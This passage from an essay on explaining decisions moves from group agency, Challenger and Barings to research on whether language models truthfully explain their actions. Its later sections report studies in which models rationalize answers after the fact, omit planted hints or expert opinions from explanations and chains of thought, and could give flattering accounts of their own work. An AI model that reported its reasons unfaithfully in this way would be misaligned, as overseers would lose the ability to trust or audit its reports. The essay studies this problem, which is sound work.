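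Most groups do not vote on their reasons, and Pettit acknowledges that members often support a decision for their own reasons. But he argues that as a group's decisions accumulate, they constrain what it can decide next. For example, a party that promises in March not to raise taxes, and in June to spend more on defence, cannot easily promise in September to spend more on everything else. If its members ignore the earlier promises, voters will stop taking it seriously.

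If the directors announced that they had bought the firm for its customers, they too would find it awkward to close its sales office a year later. The consistency that Pettit expects of a group may therefore come partly from reasons made up after an act, as when the kitchen wholesaler renewed its lease for the sake of its two-site strategy.

Researchers disagree about how much the voting puzzles prove. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports what it calls a first empirical test of arguments like Pettit's, and finds no gap between groups' attitudes and those of their members. It concludes that the puzzles help people design institutions but do not show that groups have minds. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), the legal scholars who first described the puzzle in courts, point out that a group whose members' views are divided in this paradoxical way is hard to hold accountable for reasoned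 choice.

Members can also vote dishonestly. If A knew that the chair would ask about patents and customers separately, he could work out that the purchase would fail. To save it, he could claim to think the customers are valuable. B would agree, the premise would pass by two to one, and the board would buy the firm. The minutes, written before the purchase, would record a shared reason that only B believed. On Pettit's view, the customers' value would presumably still be the board's reason, because the agreed procedure produced that reason. To learn why the directors voted as they did, an investigator would need A's private emails.

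### Which reason made the difference?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson influentially argued in a 1963 paper that people's reasons are causes of what they do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, his main motivation was that people may have many reasons for an act but do it because of only one, and he thought the difference had to be causal. On his view, as Lepore and Ludwig put it, a reason both makes the act look at least minimally sensible to the person and brings it about.

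The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference between a good reason for an act and the reason someone did it. A government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce obesity in children, which is a good reason for it, but some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. They might have known about both when they voted. If they voted for the tax only because of their shares, "they did it for the children" is false, even though the tax is good for children.

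*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, says his main argument is that there is no real alternative to treating reasons as causes. Other philosophers have since proposed alternatives. One is that the intention a person has while acting settles their reason, whether or not it causes the act. On both views, an account of someone's reason is true or false depending on how things were when they acted, so the dispute matters less to an investigator than it might seem.

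Davidson held that we can attribute a belief or desire to someone only by fitting it into a wider pattern of beliefs, desires and actions that makes reasonable sense. He also thought that whether a cause explains its effect depends on how we describe the cause. If Jack wakes Jill by stomping into her room, "Jack walked in" refers to the same event but does not explain why she woke. So even an account of one person's reason involves interpretation, but the interpretation can still be mistaken.

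An account can also be true but incomplete. Sandis (2015) argues that people often report correctly which considerations they acted on without knowing why those considerations seemed like reasons to them. This argument resembles Schutz's idea of because-motives.

Davidson was writing about individuals, but his idea helps explain the board's decision. The motion would have failed if A had stopped believing in the patents or if B had stopped believing in the customers. Both beliefs were therefore causes of the purchase, and an account that mentions only one is incomplete. A truthful explanation of what the board did need not include a shared reason.

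### Why did NASA launch Challenger?

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that cold weather might stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. Thiokol advised against launching the next morning, but its managers reversed that advice after talking among themselves. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

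The night before the launch, Thiokol faxed NASA a page of engineering reasons for going ahead, including that the temperature data were inconclusive and that the backup seal would hold. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, concluded that Thiokol had changed its advice to accommodate a major customer, not for the reasons it had given.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first expected to find something similar. She had studied corporate misconduct, and early press coverage led her to think that misconduct lay behind the launch, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a page by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. She changed her mind after working through the documents. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996), she argued that people at NASA had gradually come to accept evidence of a fault as normal. The commission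 and the press had instead concluded that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers, according to Psych Safety's online guide to the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan said she had spent years reading documents from flight readiness reviews, the meetings where staff decided whether a shuttle was fit to fly. From these she traced decisions about the O-rings back through several years. She also thought that too few working engineers had testified to the commission.

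Hot gas had damaged the O-rings on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttles kept returning. NASA also waived its own requirements for the O-rings. Retro Report's documentary *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* reports that this effectively made it acceptable to fly with minor damage. In the film, Vaughan says staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

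The people who wrote these documents did not know that a shuttle would be lost, so the documents are strong evidence that safety standards had slipped before the last night. They are weaker evidence about why the managers overruled the engineers that night. Staff wrote the review papers to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, so we would expect them to explain why a risk was acceptable and to leave out that a delay would annoy headquarters. The schedule could therefore have had a strong influence even if the papers contain little about it.

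Both explanations may be right. A US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), lists Vaughan's main causes in addition to schedule pressure: the tendency to explain away unwelcome test results, and the scattering of knowledge among groups that kept it to themselves. Years of safe returns could have made the engineers' warning sound weak, and the schedule could explain why nobody waited for a warmer day.

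The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in 1999 that Vaughan had put culture in the place of power. The engineers still objected to the risk that night, and people with more authority overruled them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, also opposed launching, and he told the commission about the discussion the night before. Aerossurance notes that his later book describes untruthful behaviour by some people at NASA and Thiokol after the accident. This is a reason to distrust what those people said about their motives, but it does not prove that they knew beforehand that the launch was too dangerous, since people may lie about an honest mistake because it looks terrible afterwards.

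The word "deviance" is also Vaughan's. By her account, staff thought they were managing a known problem by the approved methods, so they would not have said they were deviating from anything. Like Weick writing about Bhopal, she already knew the outcome when she picked out the decisions that mattered. In the preface to the later edition, she argues that a similar process led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. If the same pattern recurred with mostly different people, that supports her account, although she made the comparison herself, after the second disaster.

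A third explanation is groupthink, in which members of a close group put agreement before criticism. The magazine Astronomy reports that this was the leading theory until Vaughan's book. Supporters of the theory noted that NASA had never lost anyone in flight and that the engineers who objected worked for an outside firm. All three explanations draw on many of the same facts, as a constructionist would expect. But they differ in more than emphasis, because if the managers believed that night that the joint would probably fail, Vaughan is wrong about them, whether or not anyone can now prove it.

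NASA also resembled Pettit's groups much more than Congress does. It had a formal procedure for deciding whether a shuttle was safe, and managers with the authority to decide for it. By January 1986, the agency was on record as accepting some damage to the O-rings. Anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to explain why this flight was different, and the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers. If this is right, "the risk is acceptable" was NASA's reason in a fairly literal sense. It existed before the launch, and a manager could have acted on it despite private doubts.

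To tell whether the schedule also mattered, we would need to know whether the same managers would have launched if waiting had no drawbacks. Earlier flights could provide some evidence. If NASA had usually postponed launches after equally uncertain warnings when it had plenty of time, the schedule would look more important than Vaughan's readers tend to think.

### Inquiries that reassure

Governments expect public inquiries to restore confidence as well as to establish what went wrong. The British management scholar Andrew Brown argues that the need to reassure people affects how inquiry reports are written. His paper *Making Sense of Inquiry Sensemaking* (2000) analyses the report of the Allitt Inquiry into nurse Beverley Allitt's attacks on children on Ward 4 of Grantham and Kesteven Hospital.

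Brown treated the report as an exercise in sensemaking. He argued that it used the themes of normalization, observation and absolution to construct a persuasive, lifelike story, and that this made the disaster less political. On his reading, the report helped restore trust in medicine and nursing by allowing parents whose children were about to go into hospital to believe that somebody understood what had happened and that the profession as a whole was sound.

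He later made a similar argument about the inquiry into Barings, a British merchant bank that collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, secretly lost huge sums. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) came out that July. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) records that the board had to draw lessons for the Bank of England's supervision as well as for other banks. The board's members may have preferred an account that left the system looking basically sound, because their regular job was to advise the Bank of England on supervision.

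But a reassuring account can be true. If the inquiry into a bridge collapse finds the faulty bolt, drivers have good reason to trust other bridges again. Brown would have to point to evidence that the investigators had but left out, or to a conclusion that their evidence did not support, to show that the need for reassurance had distorted a report. He cannot do this by closely reading the report alone. Brown also chose his interpretation, and a reader who did not already think of reports as sensemaking might have noticed other things in the same text.

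The Barings report also shows that an inquiry can establish what someone did without explaining why. The Independent complained that the report mostly did not try to explain why Leeson had taken his unauthorized positions, or when he first realized he could hide them. Leeson had refused to speak to the inquiry, but its members could still work out what he traded and how the losses arose, because those facts did not depend on his explanation.

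Other writers have focused on the bank's managers. Drummond (2002), in *Living in a fool's paradise*, asks why they failed to act on clear signs of wrongdoing during almost three years in which Leeson seemed to be making phenomenal profits. Her account and the inquiry's could match on every trade and still centre on different people. The warning signs existed before the collapse, but an investigator has to show separately that managers saw them as warnings at the time.

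### Ingredients and ordering

An investigator can often discover what people in an organization believed and wanted when it made a decision, what they said to each other, who had authority to decide, and how they voted. She may have to construct a single reason from these facts by deciding which considerations mattered, whether people shared them, and whether the organization acted for those reasons. The board's press release draws on real beliefs, since A did believe in the patents and B in the customers, but the company's writers combined them into a single reason.

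People in an organization sometimes settle on a reason before they act. The plainest evidence would be an earlier document that connects the reason to the act and that the other decision-makers accepted. Suppose the chair of the board had written to all three directors, "We should buy this firm for its patents, and walk away if they turn out to be weak," and two of them had replied that they agreed. A later press release citing the patents would then be reporting a reason the board already had. If the directors had instead authorized one person to make acquisitions alone, that person's own email about the patents might be enough.

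Since people can write documents for show and vote dishonestly, it also helps to look at what they did. Directors who want a firm's patents will probably pay lawyers to examine them, and may not call any customers. They might lower their offer if a court cancelled one of the patents during the negotiations, or have turned down another firm the year before because it had no patents, despite its excellent customers. None of these facts alone proves that the directors wanted the patents beforehand, but together they would be hard to explain if the directors had settled on that reason only after the purchase.

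The investigator should also ask what would have changed the decision. If the board would have gone ahead for the customers even without the patents, then "we bought it for the patents" is too simple, whatever the chair wrote. For Challenger, a private note from that night saying that the joint would probably fail but the launch could not wait would support the account that managers knowingly took the risk. Notes from 1984 in which engineers called the damage intolerable while signing it off as acceptable would seriously weaken Vaughan's account.

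Evidence of this kind can exist even when nobody wrote down a strategy. The wholesaler's manager might have turned down a cheaper building next to the main warehouse because a flood would reach both. In that case, the firm would have had at least the beginnings of a two-site strategy when he signed the lease, although nobody called it that until the annual report.

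## When an AI system is asked why it acted, where does the answer come from?

Suppose the kitchen wholesaler had put an AI agent, instead of a warehouse manager, in charge of floor space. The agent reads the stock figures, compares three listings and signs the lease on the second building. A week later, a director asks why it leased the building, and within seconds the agent answers that pallets were blocking the aisles and that the landlord had offered two months rent-free.

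The manager would have searched his memory, however imperfectly. A language model takes the text so far, computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds a token and repeats. That text includes the stock figures, the listings and the signed lease, and it now ends with the director's question. The model therefore produces its answer through a new computation, which starts after the act and includes the record of the act in its input.

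This computation may not use whatever led to the lease. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that a model could reconstruct a plausible story from its answer alone. For example, anyone who saw "two months rent-free" in a listing next to a signed lease could guess that the offer had mattered.

But the model can use more than the text. As it processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal states, which it uses when processing later words. If the director asks the same model in the same conversation, the states from the moment of signing are still available, or the software can recompute them from the same text. These states may represent considerations that the agent never put into words.

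If that conversation is over and the director pastes the agent's activity log into a new one, the log is the model's only record of the signing. It may be the same model, but it is now in the position of an outside auditor. An auditor can be right, like the one who found that the ordering software was rounding up to full pallets, and a second copy of a model at least tends to react as the first did. But its answer will probably still begin "I leased the building because", so the director can't tell from the wording which kind of answer she is reading.

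### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of the company's language model Claude, added 36 and 59. Some of the model's components estimated the sum, while others worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Combining these results gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one and added the tens.

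That is the method schools teach, and the model presumably learned to describe it from the many texts that explain it. It correctly justifies the answer of 95, but it appears not to be what the model had just done. The researchers' tracing method captures only part of what happens inside a model, so they may have missed something. The example also shows how the model calculated, not why it acted. Still, an agent could explain a lease in much the same way, by giving the reasons people usually give for leasing a building.

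In the addition example, the model had done something it could have described correctly. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a case where there was nothing to describe. The researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. A person who agreed to this would have an option in mind, but the models did not. The text was identical in every run, so the internal state was too, and any choice held there would have been the same each time. When asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

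After a model had named an option, its later preference matched that option in about 99 percent of the continuations. Its explanations also fit whichever option it had named, so it was giving reasons for a choice it had made only when it answered. In a control condition, the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, and the models then gave that reason.

So the same kind of question can lead a model to recover a reason or construct one, depending on whether a reason existed. But in the control condition, the reason was written out and labelled as a reason, and an outsider with the full text could have found it just as easily. A model might be worse at identifying an influence on its answer that wasn't presented as a reason.

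### The planted expert opinion

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models can write orderly explanations that omit a feature of the prompt that swayed their answers. Eftekharizadeh applied the same method to explanations given after the answer, using 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a standard set of reasoning problems. Each model answered every question twice, once on its own and once after a sentence stating that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was, say, (C). The expert's option was always wrong.

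Without the expert-opinion sentence, three of the models picked the option in question about 22 percent of the time. Adding the sentence raised that figure by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. (The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.) The increase was smaller, 29.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested later.

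Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen the expert's option. Three of the four attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of their explanations, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4 percent. These counts look reliable, because Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that a keyword search had flagged and then checked the rest for missed mentions. The keyword search had missed only eight mentions across all 8,464 explanations, and in seven of those the 48-token limit had cut off the text just before the word that would have identified the expert.

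That limit is only a few dozen words, so longer explanations might have mentioned the expert more often. The question was also ambiguous. "Why did you choose (C)?" could be a question about the model's motive or a request to justify the answer, and a model that lists points in favour of (C) has at least done the second. But someone who relied on these explanations to learn what had influenced the model would almost always have missed the main cause.

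The experiment also replaced the model's answer with the expert's option when the model had rejected the expert's advice, so the model had to explain a choice it had never made. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites research showing that people can do this too, giving convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7 percent of the cases where its answer had been replaced, but in only 3.1 percent of those where it had followed the expert's advice. Eftekharizadeh doesn't explain this difference, and the other two models for which the paper compares these rates did not show the same pattern.

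### Why silence about a cause proves little

A model that never mentions the expert may still have used the expert's opinion when it wrote the explanation. Suppose the warehouse manager leased the building because his boss had recommended it, and later told an auditor that he liked the loading bays. The auditor could not tell from this answer whether the manager had forgotten the recommendation, or remembered it and mentioned the loading bays because his boss had praised them.

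Researchers have to examine a model's internal states to distinguish these possibilities, and Eftekharizadeh's main concern is how easily that can mislead them. In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied internal states from the point where the model answered to the point where it explained its answer. This shifted the likely wording of the explanation by 0.194 on the paper's scale. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189. This suggests that inserting foreign states disturbed the model in much the same way whatever they contained, so the first shift is not good evidence that the copied states carried the expert's opinion.

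In the paper's main test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in the internal states that showed which option the expert had named. Such a pattern was easy to find, and in Llama-3.2-3B it accounted for about 95 percent of the relevant variation. Erasing it had about 0.28 percent as much effect on how the model was likely to begin its explanation as a different expert opinion would have had. That effect was tiny, but clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random pattern with similar statistical properties. From this result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the explanation depended on what the expert had said.

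Eftekharizadeh then repeated the search with scrambled labels, so that the pattern it found no longer matched the option the expert had named. Erasing this pattern still produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Under the rule Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, the scrambled version had to produce reliably less than half. Most of the apparent influence of the expert's opinion could therefore have come from the procedure of finding and erasing a pattern.

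The explanations may still have used the expert's opinion. The test changed one simple pattern at one point in the text, and the opinion could have influenced the explanation by another route or in a more complicated form. Llama-3.2-1B did pass one version of the test, but in that case the edits to the real pattern were roughly three to twelve times as large as those to the control patterns, which might explain the difference. Changing the expert's opinion also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these two changes. Eftekharizadeh therefore leaves open whether the models' explanations had causal access to the expert's opinion, meaning that the opinion itself, and not only the answer it had produced, influenced them.

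The omission matters to the wholesaler's director in either case. But if the information does reach the computation that produces the explanation, a model might learn to include it.

### Training a model to report on itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: B" at the end. They then asked whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. The answer would change in roughly half the cases, but before training on this task, the model said so only 8.6 percent of the time. It got both parts right in 8.9 percent of cases before training and in 83.4 percent after training on examples of its own behaviour.

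To see whether Qwen had an advantage in explaining itself, the researchers trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour. Llama reached 58.1 percent. Qwen also did better than Llama, by 64.0 percent to 54.1, at predicting how altering Qwen's internal states would change its output. If the answers had depended only on what any model could learn from the examples, the two models should have done about equally well.

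These are large improvements, but the models were answering much narrower questions than "why did you do that?" The researchers told the model which part of the input to consider, whereas a director who suspects nothing would not know to ask about an expert's opinion. Training also changes a model, so the trained Qwen was, strictly speaking, describing an earlier version of itself.

The advantage may also come more from a model's similarity to the system it describes than from special access to its own workings. Li and colleagues trained models to describe what particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and its close relative Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. A model might answer the question about the hint by working out how a system like it would respond, much as the manager's twin might guess why he signed the lease.

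Felix Binder and colleagues had used a similar comparison in *Looking Inward* (2025). A model could predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than an equally capable model trained on records of that behaviour, but only on fairly simple tasks. Also in 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as apartments or loans by giving particular weights to their features. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy, and further training improved their reports. The weights are closer to motives because they guided the models' choices, although the researchers had put them there.

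In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. He added the pattern for a concept to Claude's internal states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Even with the most favourable settings, the best models detected and named the concept in only about 20 percent of trials.

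In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply, as if Claude had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the word's concept to Claude's internal states from just before the word, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. This suggests that Claude was drawing on its earlier states as well as on the text. Its claim that it had meant the word was still wrong, because Lindsey had altered those states.

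Others doubt that experiments of this kind show introspection. In a 2026 paper, *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh and colleagues asked what a claim of introspection requires. According to Eftekharizadeh, they found that earlier positive results did not hold up against predictions made from the input alone. If a program that sees only the text can produce the same report, the report is no evidence that a model consulted anything else. Models can probably sometimes report more than an outside observer could, but so far the best evidence comes from artificial tasks and from models that researchers have trained or altered for the purpose.

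### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Eftekharizadeh's models had one to eight billion parameters, and companies generally use much larger ones as agents. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model classified a film review as positive or negative, then tried to change its own classification by editing the review as little as possible. The researchers gave the edited review back to the model to check whether its classification changed.

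Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and success rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence for the label. Results were similar when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. That may be right, but a model could also succeed by using words that generally make a review negative. If it changes "a triumph" to "a disaster", almost any competent reader will change the label, including readers who judged the original review for different reasons. A harder test would use reviews that a model had misjudged because of an odd feature, and check whether it edited that feature.

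When the researchers had a model name the key evidence before editing, its edits were smaller and matched human judgment better, but they were less faithful explanations of the model's behaviour. Keeping the classification and the edit in a single conversation gave the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 settings. This fits the idea that a model explains itself better when the original context is available, although seeing its first answer may simply have reminded it what to change.

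Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three models with seven or eight billion parameters answer questions about short passages. A different model then guessed how each would answer another question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exact guesses by only 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points. Stating which sentence had most affected the answer raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. Reasoning written before the answer helped more than either, though this does not establish that it shows a model's real reasons.

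Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models, most of them recent and large. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers about happiness, and the models had to match each answer to its author. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. After each of 603 attempts, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the model what had led to its choices.

When DeepSeek V4 had no information about where the answers came from, it got 23 percent of the matches right, while guessing would be expected to get 33 percent. Its average stated confidence was 88 percent. It also named its own stereotyping more readily than the other models did, using the word or a variant of it in 68 of 114 explanations. These explanations may not reflect self-knowledge, because the model had just learned that the formal answer came from a teenager, and anyone who compared that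 fact with its guesses could reach the same diagnosis.

The diagnosis may well be correct, since the weaker models did tend to assign formal writing to adults. Lee's study used only three pieces of writing and identified mentions of stereotypes by counting words, so it can't show how often such diagnoses are right. It does show that a model that gives good explanations of its mistakes after seeing the answer may still judge badly beforehand.

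### Choosing to praise Putin

In people, an act can change the attitude behind it as well as the explanation for it. Students who had lied for one dollar, for example, came to rate a dull task as more enjoyable. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something similar happens in OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 favourable essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 hostile ones and 50 about an unrelated topic in statistics. After each essay, it rated Putin on four questions. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge, but it still rated him much higher after favourable essays than after unrelated ones, and much lower after hostile ones.

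This might only show that a model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it. The second study, with 900 runs, was meant to separate that tendency from something more like human commitment. In half the runs, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them, which is a standard instruction in experiments on dissonance. These were the average ratings, on a scale where 0 is the average of all the runs and higher numbers are more favourable:

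| Essay | Ordered | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hostile to Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between favourable and hostile essays was about a third larger when GPT-4o had an apparent choice. Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays, in case GPT-4o had simply written better ones in those runs and been persuaded by them. Controlling for the ratings barely changed the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o showed a functional analogue of a human self, but stressed that this did not mean it was sentient.

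GPT-4o's behavior is less like people's than it looks. According to Lehr and colleagues, people who are ordered to write an essay usually change their attitudes little, but GPT-4o's expressed attitudes changed a great deal in that condition. About three quarters of the gap in the table appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice, so most of the gap probably comes from the effect of earlier text on later text, which leaves about a quarter to explain.

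Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study in three versions, sometimes having the model write the essay and sometimes supplying it in their own message. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position either way. Nobody needs to justify an essay that somebody else wrote, so the shift alone is poor evidence of dissonance. They did not repeat the second study, so they did not test the effect of choice, but they argue that small changes in a prompt's wording often have large effects on a model and that "freely choose" could be one such change. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human and say they have new data against the critique.

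Authorship can matter in other settings. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with its own earlier answer when it could see that answer. The tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from a different model. This counts against the idea that models treat text the same way regardless of who wrote it. But a label naming an answer's author is also text, and a model could learn from human writing that people defend their own answers more than other people's.

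A model may also have learned what such experiments are supposed to find. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises this problem for classic psychology experiments, including Solomon Asch's on conformity, in which people often went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. It reports that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, though the name itself may have worked as an instruction. GPT-4o could have recognized the experiment in Lehr and colleagues' prompt even without the word "dissonance", because the prompt's wording about free choice closely follows published studies. It could then have produced the expected pattern without anything like the process that produces it in people.

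Even if the effect of choice is real, the experiment tested only one of Salancik's conditions for commitment. GPT-4o's essay was not public in a way that could affect the model's reputation, and whether the essay could be withdrawn had no consequences for the model. An experiment on commitment would need to vary publicity and revocability too, for example by telling the model that the essay had already been published under its name.

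### How far the likeness to Weick goes

Weick's recipe, in which people learn what they think from what they say, also describes language models well. In the secret-choice experiment, the models had no preferred option until they named one, and their later preferences and explanations followed from that choice. Each answer becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, much as the control-room operator's log entry shaped how she treated the gauge an hour later. The addition example shows that the resulting account can be plausible but inaccurate.

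But the operator remembered her conclusion when she moved on to the next task. A language model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, so after a conversation ends, the next run has no record of the act or the explanation unless somebody saves one in a file that it can read. An agent can therefore have something like a cause map, but it consists of stored notes that anyone with access can read, edit or delete.

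*Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people rated similar items, chose between them and then rated them again. Their ratings rose for items they had chosen and fell for items they had rejected, but only when they correctly remembered the choice. This held for both healthy people and patients with amnesia. If a model's commitment to a choice similarly depends on the text in its context, deleting the record of that choice should remove the commitment completely.

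Weick also expected people to shape their accounts to protect their identity. The wholesaler's directors answer to shareholders, and the operator could lose a job. An agent has no career and does not carry embarrassment from one run to the next, so it seems to have no reputation of its own to protect. Its explanations could still flatter it, because it learned to explain actions from text by people who did have reputations to protect, and because companies train models partly on which answers people prefer. A model might therefore describe a careless lease as a careful one without having anything like the directors' motive.

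Investigators can also rerun a model's decision with one detail changed, which they can't do with a person like the warehouse manager. If an agent had signed the lease, they could restore the text it had just before signing, delete the rent-free offer from the listing and run it again. They would need to run both versions many times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If the agent signed in 90 of 100 runs with the offer and in only 20 of 100 without it, the offer made a difference, whatever reason the agent gave the director.

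## Does reasoning that an AI system writes before acting show its reasons?

Many language models now write a chain of thought before they answer or act. If the agent that leased the second building did this, its transcript might contain a passage about blocked aisles and two months rent-free just before the signature. Like the manager's email to the landlord, this passage would predate the lease, so the agent couldn't have made it up to fit a lease it had already signed.

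But reasoning written before an act can still come after the decision. The agent may have settled on signing as soon as it read the listings, and then written an argument for it. It may have left out what swayed it, such as a tendency to pick whichever listing comes first. Or it may have included a true statement that had no effect on whether it signed, for instance that two sites are safer than one in a flood.

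### Hints that go unmentioned

Omissions are the easiest of these problems to test for, because experimenters can supply the influence themselves. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a longer one is more likely to disclose an influence.

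Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. On average, models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5 percent.

These rates also depend on how acknowledgments are counted. When Young classified the same 10,276 influenced answers by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize a hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. In either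 case, someone who reads only the final answer misses many of the acknowledgments in the chain of thought.

Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers that used 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, a chain of thought may be least complete when the agent has acted well and nobody is likely to investigate.

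A hint can affect what a model writes even when the model doesn't mention it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, collected 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted its opening sentences under the same question, this time without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The model gave the wrong answer more often as they pasted more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30 percent less often when it had a hint.

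Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their view, the model does use the text to work towards its answer, but the hint biases which facts it recalls and when it goes back to check them. The text may not contain any single sentence that a reader could identify as false.

They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates, using the same résumés under names stereotypical of Black or white men and women. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning, but the names changed how often certain considerations appeared, such as whether the candidate was overqualified. For eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, these differences accounted on average for 77.5 percent of the gap between Black women and white men. A manager who screened candidates this way could sincerely say that he had rejected someone as overqualified,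 without noticing that he raised the point more often for some people than for others.

### Arguments for an answer already fixed

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that answers no to both must be wrong about one of them.

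In one pair of questions, researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time writing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It gave that wrong answer 126 times out of 200.

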